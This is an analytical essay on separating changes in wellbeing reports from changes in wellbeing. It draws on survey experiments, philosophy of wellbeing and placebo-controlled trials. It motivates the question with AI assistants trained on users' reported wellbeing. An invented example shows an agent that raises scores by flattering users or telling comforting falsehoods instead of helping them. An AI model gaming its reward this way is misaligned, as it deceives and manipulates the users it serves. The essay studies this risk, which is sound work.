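# Separating influence on the wellbeing report from influence on wellbeing itself

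## What is the difference between wellbeing and a report of it?

A wellbeing report is a person's answer to a question about how they feel or how their life is going. Wellbeing is how well their life is actually going for them. Doctors, psychologists and government statisticians use reports to learn about wellbeing because no instrument measures it directly. For many purposes, it is enough that the two roughly match. The match matters much more when someone has a stake in the answer and can influence the person giving it.

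AI assistants may soon be rewarded for what users report about their wellbeing. Companies now train them largely on short-term preferences. Raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this teaches assistants to please, and that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode aimed at long-term wellbeing. They suggest following up with users days or weeks after a conversation, at first to evaluate the assistant and later, where the measures prove valid, to train it. Anthropic already studies its users' wellbeing, though for research. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 users of its assistant, Claude, and links their wellbeing more closely to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. If users' answers became the reward, an assistant could earn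 it either by improving their lives or by changing how they answer.

### The usual questions

The best-known wellbeing question is about life as a whole. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect life-satisfaction data in national household surveys, according to the OECD (2025). The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD wants a considered judgment, and tells interviewers that the question isn't about the person's current mood. It also advises survey designers to put the question early, away from items on health or household finances. That advice makes sense only if nearby questions can change people's answers without changing their lives.

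Other questions are about how people feel in the moment. In a time-use diary, people list what they did and rate each episode from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel. De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, give a typical item: "To what extent do you feel [happy] right now?"

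Symptom questionnaires cover narrower topics and a longer period. The Patient Health Questionnaire-4, which screens for anxiety and depression, lists four problems, such as "feeling nervous, anxious or on edge". People mark how often each has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, and a higher total is worse. The WHO-5 index has five positive statements, such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", and a final score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. On the *Insomnia Severity Index* (2018), people rate their difficulty falling asleep, staying asleep and waking too early, as well as how satisfied they are with their sleep and how much it worries them. So a person who sleeps as badly as before but stops worrying about it could get a better score.

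### What the answers are supposed to track

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else, and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true or, in a more demanding version, the desires they would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theorists think wellbeing includes goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are not just forms of pleasure or of getting what one wants. A person's report of their wellbeing can be wrong under any of these theories, because people misremember how they felt over two weeks, believe a desire has come true when it has not, and can be content without friends or knowledge.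 There is less room for error if wellbeing consists in the person's own judgment of satisfaction. L. W. Sumner has built a theory of wellbeing on life satisfaction.

### From a state to a number

*Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* lists the steps people take to report their wellbeing: they read the item, think about what it means, observe their own behaviour, thoughts or feelings, and pick an option. Their memory, the standard they compare themselves with, their habits in using a scale and their wish to please whoever is asking also affect the answer. These steps and influences together make up the reporting process. The reporting offset is the part of a change in the report that does not come from a change in wellbeing.

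Offsets are hard to see because researchers usually have nothing to compare the report with. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, point out that when someone's stress ratings fall over a week, nobody can tell without an outside reference whether the stress fell or the person began rating it differently. Researchers tend to conclude that the stress fell. The team therefore studied sitting and movement, which, unlike life satisfaction, a sensor can measure. For seven days, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and answered five phone prompts a day about how long they had been sitting or moving. Among people who reported on the previous two hours, the answers drifted away from the sensor readings. Relative to those readings, reported activity at first fell by about 1.9 minutes per hour with each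 day of the study, and reported sitting rose by about 1.4. People who reported on the previous five minutes showed no such drift. The effect is modest and depends on the design of the questions, but here the reports plainly changed independently of the behavior they described.

### Causal graphs

Causal graphs can represent the two kinds of change separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with the example of a gas grill. The variables are the things that can change: the position of the knob, the gas level, the igniter, the flame, and how well done the meat is. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, so the graph includes knob → gas level → flame → meat. A chain of arrows that all point the same way is called a directed path. The flame is a mediator between gas and meat, which means that the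 gas produces part or all of its effect on the meat through the flame. A missing arrow means that one variable doesn't directly affect another. There is no arrow from the knob to the meat because turning the knob affects the meat only through the gas.

The arrows represent equations. For example, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not). Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which overrides its equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat would come out well done, but someone forces the flame to low by other means. This breaks the arrows that point into the flame. The knob and gas level stay the same, but the meat comes out rare, because the change affects only what follows the flame along the arrows. A randomised drug trial works in the same way. A coin flip determines who takes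 the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses them. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that reinforcement learning repeats, in which the agent observes the situation, acts, and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's sole objective is to maximise the total reward. That objective does not include whatever the reward is supposed to represent.

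### One graph with five variables

For an assistant that earns its reward from wellbeing reports, five variables are enough to start with:

- A, the assistant's action
- B, the user's beliefs
- W, the user's wellbeing
- M, the reporting process
- R, the report, which is also the reward

The action can reach the report by three routes. Along A→W→R, the assistant makes the user's life better and the user says so. Along A→M→R it changes only the answering: it puts the user in a generous mood towards the questionnaire, say, or reminds them of people who are worse off. The remaining route, A→B→W→R, runs through what the user believes. Good news makes people feel better, and it does so whether or not it is true. (The graph leaves out an arrow from B to M, which a real case might need, since a new belief can also shift the standard by which someone answers.)

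Being asked can also change how one feels, so the graph needs an arrow from the report back to wellbeing, R→W. Together, R→W and W→R would make a loop, which causal graphs of this kind do not allow. Dating the variables removes the loop, because Monday's wellbeing affects Monday's answer, which affects Tuesday's wellbeing.

Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues (2025), in *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression*, reviewed 14 qualitative studies and found participants who said that reporting their mood also affected it. One would fill in the questionnaire in a decent mood, get a result that indicated a much worse one, start to doubt their ability to judge their own state, and feel worse. Many others found the monitoring therapeutic. The average effect looks small. Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory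 Assessment Interventions*, pooled eight randomised trials with 1,230 participants and found no robust effect on symptoms in either direction. In three of those trials, however, a nurse also watched the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse, so the averages do not isolate the effect of answering. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, put the prevalence of worsened mood at about 2%. They could not establish that the monitoring caused it, and only 15 of their 77 studies reported adverse events.

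De Vuyst and colleagues ran a cleaner but small test. They randomly assigned 90 students to rate positive emotions, negative emotions or largely unemotional states such as thirst and itching, ten times a day for a week. None of the three sets of ratings drifted. But the researchers had only the students' own ratings, so they could not have detected a real improvement in mood if harsher rating had cancelled it out.

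### Three ways to raise a score

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user sleeps badly. Before the user answers the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction question, an assistant can (a) fix the sleep problem, (b) leave the problem alone and compliment the user just before the questionnaire, or (c) tell the user a comforting falsehood, such as that sleep this poor doesn't affect health. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example puts wellbeing on the same scale as the report, switches off the return arrow, and treats the change in the report as the change in wellbeing plus the reporting offset. All changes are relative to an assistant that does nothing.

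| Action | Change in wellbeing | Reporting offset | Change in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fix the sleep problem | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| (b) Compliment before the questionnaire | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| (c) Comforting falsehood | +0.9, through belief | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The whole effect of (a) goes through A→W→R. A compliment is pleasant to hear, which accounts for the 0.2 in (b), but most of its effect goes through M. Most of the falsehood's effect goes through A→B→W→R, and it adds 0.3 through M. Whether an increase in wellbeing based on a false belief should count as a gain is disputed.

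Ranked by the report, the order is b, c, a, but ranked by wellbeing it is a, c, b. An agent that learns from the report will settle on the compliment, which does the user the least good. It can do so without wanting to deceive anyone, because the compliment gets a reward of 1.7 and fixing the sleep problem gets only 1.0.

The follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose would probably reduce the effect in (b), because much of that effect depends on the compliment coming just before the questionnaire. They would probably help less with (c), because the user may go on believing the falsehood for weeks.

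The reversal happens because the error depends on the action, which statisticians call differential measurement error. If every action came with the same offset of +1.5, the reports would rise by 2.5, 1.7 and 2.4, and the order would again be a, c, b. Random error averages out over many users, but differential error remains however much data is collected. A thousand complimented users still report 1.7 points more on average.

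In principle, an intervention could separate influence on the report from influence on wellbeing. Holding the reporting process M at its usual setting would break the arrow from A to M, and reports would then rise by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, exactly as wellbeing does. But nobody can fix how a person answers questions, and neither W nor M can be observed. If the user started at 6.0 on both wellbeing and report and now answers 7.7, that answer fits a wellbeing of 6.2 with an offset of 1.5 just as well as a wellbeing of 7.7 with no offset.

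## Can a life-satisfaction report change while wellbeing stays the same?

Nobody can check a life-satisfaction score against an outside reference, so the evidence that a report has changed while wellbeing stayed the same has to be indirect. The evidence would be that something at the moment of answering caused the change, that the change disappears when the interviewer asks the question differently, and that the rest of the person's life and feelings stayed as they were.

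None of these signs alone is enough to show that only the report changed. A remark made just before the question can actually hurt or please someone, as the compliment did slightly in the invented example above. A change that disappears under a new wording may have been real but brief, or the new wording may ask about something else. Other measures can stay the same because they are too coarse to detect the change, or because they cover a different period or part of life. The signs are much stronger evidence together, especially when researchers assign the questionnaires at random.

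### Political questions and the Gallup ladder

The best-known case comes from the polling company Gallup, which in January 2008 began phoning about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day. Interviewers asked them to picture a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which rung they stood on. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) used about a million of these calls, made over three years, to study how the crisis affected people's lives.

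Some of the movements in the data were hard to explain by events. The largest of these came on 6 April 2009, when Gallup changed its questionnaire. It had been asking its political questions first, immediately before the ladder question, and that day it added a question in between. The average rose by an amount that would normally take more than a doubling of national income per head. The day's news included an earthquake in Italy and a country music award, neither of which would explain such a rise.

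Gallup had already begun to suspect the political questions, and from 6 January it had run an experiment. A random half of respondents still got political questions, such as whether they approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, while the other half got none. People who heard the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. In April Gallup began following the political questions with a buffer question, which asked people whether they were satisfied with their personal life, and the gap fell to less than 0.1 of a rung. In August Gallup dropped the question about the way things were going in the country, and the two groups' answers became indistinguishable.

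Deaton's other estimates show how large 0.6 of a rung is.

| Comparison | Difference on the 0 to 10 ladder |
|---|---|
| Political questions first, against no political questions | −0.6 |
| Political questions followed by the buffer question, against no political questions | less than 0.1 in size |
| Unemployed people, against full-time employees | −0.8 |
| National average in December 2010, against January 2008 | −0.08 |

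Three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the national average as much as the political questions did. An official whose bonus depended on the average ladder score would have gained more by reordering the questionnaire than by preventing the recession. The question order also hid the recession's effects. Raw scores had more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising, but after Deaton corrected for the political questions, scores had still not fully recovered at the end of 2010.

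The unemployment figure is less secure than the question-order figure because it compares people who may differ in other ways. Ill health, for instance, can both make someone unhappy and keep them out of work. Random assignment rules out this problem for the political questions. Unemployment also continues after the call, unlike the political questions, and the ladder doesn't measure that difference.

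The ladder result partly fits the signs of a report-only change. The timing fits, and so does the effect of the buffer, although a question about one's personal life might also cheer up someone who has been thinking about Congress. The evidence on feelings is weaker than it looks. The political questions made no significant difference to how many people reported smiling, enjoyment or happiness, but Gallup asked how people had felt the previous day, so someone whose mood sank during the call could still truthfully say that they had smiled a lot yesterday. The political questions also affected an answer other than the ladder. Some 16 questions later, people who had heard them were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. That could be a lingering bad mood, or a harsher standard of judgment that they kept using.

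One smaller result is easier to interpret. People who had heard the political questions were 1.7 percentage points more likely to say that they had felt a lot of stress the day before. The questions could not have caused stress the previous day, so on any theory of wellbeing, the difference must be a reporting offset.

Deaton and Stone (2016) found in a follow-up, *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, that being asked about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. A question about President Obama's performance raised the ratings of African Americans. The political questions also tipped the comparison between age groups in favour of the elderly. The effect therefore depends on what the question brings to each person's mind, so an analyst cannot remove it by subtracting a constant from everyone's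 score. It can also change which group appears to be better off.

A British experiment counts against the idea that any mention of politics distorts life-satisfaction reports. *An Experimental Analysis of the Impact of Survey Design* (Pudney, 2010) reports on 1,788 people in 1,100 households. Some were asked about life satisfaction early in the interview, after questions about transport, and others near the end, after questions about their political affiliation and values. The position made no significant difference for men or for women. The experiment doesn't repeat Gallup's, though, because asking people which party they support need not make them dwell on how badly the country is doing.

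### Who hears the answer

Pudney's experiment also varied how people gave their answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction was 5.67 among people interviewed by phone and 5.47 among those interviewed at home. In the home interviews, it was 5.56 among people who answered aloud and 5.30 among those who typed their answer into a laptop, out of the interviewer's hearing. A quarter of the people who answered aloud said they were completely satisfied, compared with 15% of those who typed.

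Despite the random design, these figures don't fully isolate the effect of the interview method. About a third of the people interviewed at home had originally been assigned to a phone interview that did not take place, and they all ended up in the group that answered aloud. Phone respondents were also more likely to get a two-step version of the question (satisfied or dissatisfied, and then how much), which was also associated with higher scores. The phone difference was significant only among women. It seems safe to conclude that the way of asking matters, but not that the phone by itself adds 0.2.

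The British Household Panel Survey allows a closer comparison because it collected two answers from the same person, though about job satisfaction rather than life satisfaction. From 1996, people told an interviewer how satisfied they were with their job and also answered essentially the same question on a paper form. Conti and Pudney (2008), in *If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 42,480 such pairs and found that only 45% matched. The spoken answer was one point higher than the written one in 30% of pairs and one point lower in 11%. Of the people whose written satisfaction fell from one year to the next, about 10% gave the interviewer a higher number than the year before.

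Some of this is random error, and some may come from the scales, since the interviewer's card had a label for every point and the form did not. Conti and Pudney also point out that one cannot tell from the data whether the spoken answers are too high or the written ones too low. But part of the pattern looks like a response to an audience. When their partner was in the room, women gave lower spoken answers, and these were less closely related to their written answers. Conti and Pudney speculate that some people avoid telling a partner how content they are because it would weaken their bargaining position at home.

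In 1991 the survey's answer card had labels for only three of its seven points, but in 1992 all seven had labels. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, women's answers about their job overall changed about twenty times as much between 1991 and 1992 as between 1992 and 1993, and men's changed about fourteen times as much. Changes in British jobs over a single year are unlikely to explain this, and the three points labelled in 1991 were the ones that lost their extra popularity in 1992.

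### Answering to please

A person may also give the answer they think someone is hoping for, which researchers call experimenter demand. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured it by creating it deliberately. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the researchers told some participants that they were expected to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they were expected to do less. If ordinary participants get weaker hints, their undistorted behaviour should lie between that of the two groups. The groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not significant. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour by doing more, or less, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations.

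The 11 tasks involved things like sharing money, taking risks and making an effort, and none asked about wellbeing. Other studies of demand effects give mixed results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that varied what participants were told about the hypothesis. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, though the effects varied widely. But *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), with 2,254 participants, found that telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

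The closest test to a wellbeing question comes from research on facial expressions. In three experiments with 573 students in the United States and Kenya, *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects of facial feedback* examined whether posing a smile makes people feel happier. The researchers told some students that the pose would affect their emotions, told others that it would not, and gave the rest no hypothesis. What students were told changed how much the poses affected their reported emotions, though the poses still had an effect of their own. It is hard to tell whether the instructions changed only the reports or also the feelings. A student who expects to feel happier may say so to be helpful, or may actually feel happier, just as patients sometimes feel better on a placebo.

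Knowing what someone hopes to hear therefore seems to have a small effect, and sometimes none. The experiments give more reason to worry about open requests. An assistant that told users how much a good score would help it would be doing something closer to asking for a favour than to hinting.

### If wellbeing is the judgment

On a life-satisfaction theory such as L. W. Sumner's, wellbeing is not separate from the verdict a person reaches when asked about their life, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Sumner holds that happiness is satisfaction with one's life, which involves both judging that one's life measures up to one's own standards and feeling fulfilled by it. Wellbeing is happiness of this kind, provided that the person is informed and the standards are their own. If Sumner is right, someone who sincerely comes to think that their life is going worse may really be worse off,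 and Gallup's political questions would have slightly and briefly harmed half the people it called.

The reply must first separate a changed judgment from a changed answer. A woman who tells an interviewer 6 but writes 5 on the form may think the same about her job both times. Someone who picks 7 because the card has no label for 6 has not become more satisfied, and neither has someone who adds a point as a favour to the researcher. In these cases only the answer changes, so no theory of wellbeing, including Sumner's, gives a reason to count this as a change in wellbeing. The British panel results fit this description best.

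The Gallup result may not be a case of the report changing while wellbeing stayed the same. People who had just been thinking about a country in decline may really have judged their own lives to be worse for a few minutes. Only those who disapproved of the country's direction gave lower ratings, which is consistent with that. Asking the same people again in a different way, privately and without the politics, could have helped to show whether their view of their lives had changed or only how they used the ladder. Gallup instead compared two groups of people, so its data leave both possibilities open.

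Suppose the judgments did change. Fred Feldman has raised a problem for the theory that happiness is life satisfaction, and it also applies to a theory of wellbeing based on the same judgment. If the theory refers to the judgment a person is actually making, most people at most moments have none, because they are thinking about work or dinner. If it refers to the judgment they would make if they stopped to consider their life, stopping to consider it may itself change how they see it. In the Gallup experiment, the judgment Americans would make if asked differed by 0.6 of a rung depending on what the interviewer had asked first. On Deaton's figures for income, that is about the gap between a household and one with a quarter of its income. It is hard to believe that a few poll questions can make anyone that much worse off.

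A defender of Sumner's view can answer that the satisfaction that matters is a settled attitude, which a phone call may briefly disturb but not change. The defender can then treat the effect of the political questions as error, just as a hedonist would. This answer works only if people have settled attitudes. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack have argued that people mostly do not, and that they form a judgment when asked, from whatever is on their mind. Part of their case is that when an interviewer asks the same question twice within an hour, the correlation between the two answers is no higher than 0.6. But according to the psychology blog Replication Index, this is ordinary for any single question, because single answers contain a lot of random error. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* takes the middle position that passing thoughts influence people's judgments,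 but that this does not rule out people also drawing on stable information about their lives. This position seems the most plausible. The Gallup gap also shrank after one buffer question, which suggests that people had something stable to return to.

Daniel Haybron objects that people's satisfaction with their lives depends on how they choose to look at them, as well as on how their lives are going. This objection would hold even if attitudes were perfectly stable. Someone who is ill and in pain may think it right to be grateful for what they have, and sincerely call their life satisfactory. Another person in the same condition may apply a more demanding standard and say the opposite. Both can have the facts right, because the facts don't determine which standard to apply. Haybron thinks that happiness is a person's emotional condition, including their moods and their readiness to be cheerful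 or anxious, and that this matters far more to wellbeing than their judgment of their life does. Feldman identifies happiness with taking more pleasure than displeasure in things. On both views, a person's judgment of their life can change a good deal while their wellbeing hardly changes.

A sincere and lasting change of standards is the hard case for all of them. The economist Amartya Sen describes people who are hungry and ill, and who have learned to want little and to enjoy small mercies. Deaton shares Sen's view that their contentment is a poor guide to how they are doing. An assistant could cause a much milder version of this by talking a user into expecting less from life. The survey experiments would not help detect this change, because it would not depend on the moment of answering, it would persist if the question were reworded, and it might well make the person feel better too.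 If the person did feel better, Haybron and Feldman would have to count at least part of the change as a gain in happiness. Sumner's answer would depend on whether the user understood what they were giving up and whether the lower standards were really their own.

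## What do placebo and sham-controlled trials show about self-reports?

Doctors who test treatments face much the same problem as someone who wants to reward an assistant for improving its users' lives, because neither can observe the reporting process. Doctors therefore try to make that process the same for everyone in a trial. If two groups' answers contain the same reporting offset, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it.

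### Blinding and subtraction

Blinding means concealing from patients and trial staff who got which treatment. It reduces bias from their beliefs and expectations, as Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*. A placebo is an inactive pill or inhaler that looks like the real one. A sham procedure imitates a physical treatment, for example acupuncture with a needle that doesn't pierce the skin. Some trials also have a no-treatment arm, a group that is measured the same way but gets nothing.

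Researchers can often keep the person who reads an X-ray or times a walking test from knowing who had the treatment. With self-reports, the patient does the measuring, so the report cannot be blind if the patient knows what treatment they had, as Yonis, Dean and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials*.

In a trial with treatment, placebo and no-treatment groups, the difference between treatment and placebo is what the active ingredient adds, provided that both groups hold the same beliefs about what they got. The difference between placebo and no treatment is the effect of receiving what patients believe is a treatment. This second difference combines A→B→W→R, where expecting help makes the patient feel better, with A→M→R, where only the answer changes. The no-treatment group is needed because symptoms come and go, and because people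 tend to join trials when they feel worse than usual and then improve anyway.

### The asthma trial

Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, randomised 46 patients with mild to moderate asthma, of whom 39 completed the trial. Over 12 visits, each patient was to receive each of four conditions three times, in random order: an inhaler with albuterol, a drug that opens the airways; a placebo inhaler; sham acupuncture; and no treatment. At each visit the researchers repeatedly measured how much air the patient could force out in one second. The patients also rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and the researchers converted these ratings into percentages.

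| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Reported improvement | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who believed the treatment was real | 73% | 66% | 85% | n/a |

Albuterol raised lung function by 12.6 percentage points more than the placebo inhaler did, but it raised reported improvement by only 5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with no treatment, the placebo inhaler raised lung function by only 0.4 points but raised reported improvement by 24 points. An agent rewarded for these reports would have little reason to prefer albuterol to the placebo.

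The placebo may have changed how the patients felt as well as what they said. The researchers measured airflow, while the patients rated their symptoms, and reassurance might ease the feeling of breathlessness without opening the airways. Wechsler and colleagues also suggest that people with asthma may be poor at perceiving changes in their own airflow. So a patient who reported 45% improvement after the placebo may have felt 45% better, or may have felt much the same and given the answer that seemed appropriate.

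Wechsler and colleagues doubt that the patients were trying to please them, because patients also reported a 21% improvement after no treatment, when they had no reason to expect any. This is weak evidence. Politeness could account for some of the 21%, and the scale didn't let patients report getting worse, so ordinary ups and downs would have pushed the average above zero. Patients may also feel more obliged to report improvement after being treated than after only having their breathing tested, and the no-treatment visits can't rule that out.

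The subtractions also assume that the effects of the drug and of the patient's expectations simply add up. Wechsler and colleagues mention another trial, with 610 asthma patients, in which some doctors presented the treatment especially optimistically. This improved the self-reports of patients on the placebo and did not change their lung function, but it made no difference to patients on the drug. If expectations have different effects in the two groups, subtracting one group's results from the other's does not fully remove those effects.

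### Felt relief or a different answer

Research on pain gives the best evidence that placebos can change more than people's answers. The drug naloxone blocks the receptors that the body's own opioids act on. In 1978, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields reported that naloxone increased pain in dental patients who had responded to a placebo. Later experiments also found that naloxone can weaken placebo pain relief, though it doesn't always. An answer given only out of politeness seems unlikely to depend on opioid receptors.

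Evidence from brain scans is more mixed. Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) pooled scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies in which a placebo was supposed to reduce pain. The placebo lowered people's pain ratings by about 0.66 standard deviations, but it lowered a pattern of brain activity that tracks physical pain by only about 0.08. Most of the change in the ratings had no counterpart in that pattern. Some of it may have been a change only in how people answered, but the placebo may also have changed something the pattern doesn't capture, such as how much the pain bothered them. Better scans may not settle this, because researchers built the pattern by looking for brain activity that predicts what people say about their pain.

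Placebos probably change both what people experience and how they report it, but nobody knows in what proportions. The two effects are harder to separate for life satisfaction than for pain, because there is no receptor to block and no agreed brain pattern to look for.

### How far off are the answers of unblinded patients?

Researchers cannot blind patients in many trials, so they have tried to measure how much this distorts the results. Their estimates range from no distortion to a large one.

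*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) provides the cleanest comparison. It covers 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that each contained a blinded and an unblinded comparison of the same treatment. On patients' own reports, the treatment looked better in the unblinded comparison by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. A bias of that size would make a treatment with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, conventionally called medium-sized, appear more than twice as good as it is.

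Ten of the 12 trials tested acupuncture. The researchers misled patients by telling them that the trial compared two kinds of acupuncture with no treatment, without mentioning that one kind was a sham. The unblinded comparison was therefore real acupuncture minus no treatment, and the blinded one was real acupuncture minus sham. Subtracting the blinded result from the unblinded one cancels out the real acupuncture and leaves sham minus no treatment. This difference is ambiguous in the same way as the one between the placebo inhaler and no treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think that the 0.56 mostly combines a placebo effect with patients' tendency to report what they think others expect, and their data can't separate the two.

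The distortion also varied a good deal. It was 0.63 in the acupuncture trials and 0.17 in the other two, which could be due to chance. Those two trials tested distant healing for chronic fatigue and echinacea for colds. Acupuncture patients meet a practitioner repeatedly and may expect more. The distortion was 0.59 for specific symptoms just after treatment, 0.35 for broader ratings such as quality of life, and 0.25 for symptoms at a later follow-up. Few trials had follow-ups, but these figures give some support to waiting until well after an event to ask people about their wellbeing. In one trial, blinded observers also timed 560 people with osteoarthritis on a test of getting up and walking, and the distortion on that measure was close to zero.

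A much larger study known as MetaBLIND, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no clear distortion on average. It compared trials that blinded their patients with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 132 trials with patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 1.34. A ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit. When trials whose blinding was unclear were excluded, the ratio was 1.10.

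Two reviews have pooled many such studies. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, combined two estimates for patient blinding and subjective outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, covered 47 studies and concluded that trials without blinding may modestly overestimate benefits. They rated most of this evidence as low certainty. The table puts the results on one scale, using the standard conversion from odds ratios to standard deviations.

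| Source | What it compared | Exaggeration without patient blinding, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Blinded and unblinded patients within the same 12 trials | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.71) |
| Page and colleagues | Two earlier studies, subjective outcomes | 0.37 (−0.04 to 0.77) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials (1,011), yes-or-no outcomes of all kinds | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) |
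| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials (132), patient-reported outcomes | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.27) |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. One difference in method is that Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared patients randomly assigned within the same trial, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in their patients, their care and much else. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues note that trials that take all kinds of patients under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also get weaker results, which would hide the exaggeration.

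The two studies also looked at very different outcomes. Of MetaBLIND's 132 trials, only eight measured pain, nine mental health and six quality of life. Another 28 measured symptoms of illness, and 79 fell into a catch-all category. Critics found that 68 of the trials had tested how well people remembered information. People who know which group they are in can easily give a rosier account of their pain, but knowing their group won't help them recall a fact. The critics also found that 17 of the 18 comparisons had no more than two trials on either the blinded or the unblinded side.

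Moustgaard and Hróbjartsson (2023), in *Meta-epidemiology and the MetaBLIND study*, replied to one critic, Michiel Tack, that he had raised standard issues for studies of this type and that their conclusion stood. Their conclusion may well hold for the average of those trials, but that average is of little use to someone who wants to know about ratings of mood. Hróbjartsson worked on both studies, and the MetaBLIND team itself recommended that trials continue to use blinding.

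Later reviews add less independent evidence than they seem to. Pitre and colleagues had only one study that compared blinded and unblinded patients within trials, the one by Hróbjartsson and colleagues. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* gives a ratio of 0.36 for patient-reported outcomes, which converts to 0.56 standard deviations. The interval is almost exactly the same as the one Hróbjartsson and colleagues found, so the estimate almost certainly comes from the same 12 trials.

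The distortion seems to depend on what patients expect, how much contact they have with the person treating them, and how much the question leaves to their judgment. A wellbeing assistant that talks warmly with its users every day and then asks them to rate their lives is more like acupuncture than a memory test, so assuming the distortion is near zero would be risky.

### When the effects reveal the treatment

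A blinded trial can become unblinded if the drug has obvious effects, because patients work out whether they have taken it. Researchers call this functional unblinding. Psychedelics are the extreme case, because a drug that alters perception for hours is hard to mistake for an inactive pill. The same problem arose when Jennifer Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested MDMA alongside therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Of the patients who got the drug, 94% correctly guessed which treatment they had received, as did 75% of those who got the placebo. The people who scored the symptoms did not know who had received the drug, but they based their scores on interviews with patients who mostly did know.

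Patients who get the placebo in a psychedelic trial may also be disappointed, which could make them feel worse or answer more gloomily. The gap between the groups can then widen both because the drug group reports more improvement and because the placebo group reports less. Comparing psychedelics with ordinary antidepressants by how far each beats a placebo is therefore misleading. Many patients in an antidepressant trial can't tell what they are taking, so those on placebo stay hopeful and the gap stays small.

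Balázs Szigeti and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fair by using open-label antidepressant treatment, in which patients know they are taking the drug. Patients improved about as much with this treatment as with psychedelic therapy. The apparent advantage of psychedelics may therefore be due in large part to how badly patients do in the placebo groups of psychedelic trials. Like MetaBLIND, this study compares separate trials with different patients. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement with either treatment was real.

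Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can relieve depression quickly and makes people feel detached from their bodies. To hide who received it, Theresa Lii and colleagues (2023) gave 40 depressed patients either ketamine or salt water during general anaesthesia for surgery. Only 37% later guessed correctly which they had received. Depression scores over the next three days did not differ significantly between the groups, and on the first day at least half of the patients in each group had improved greatly.

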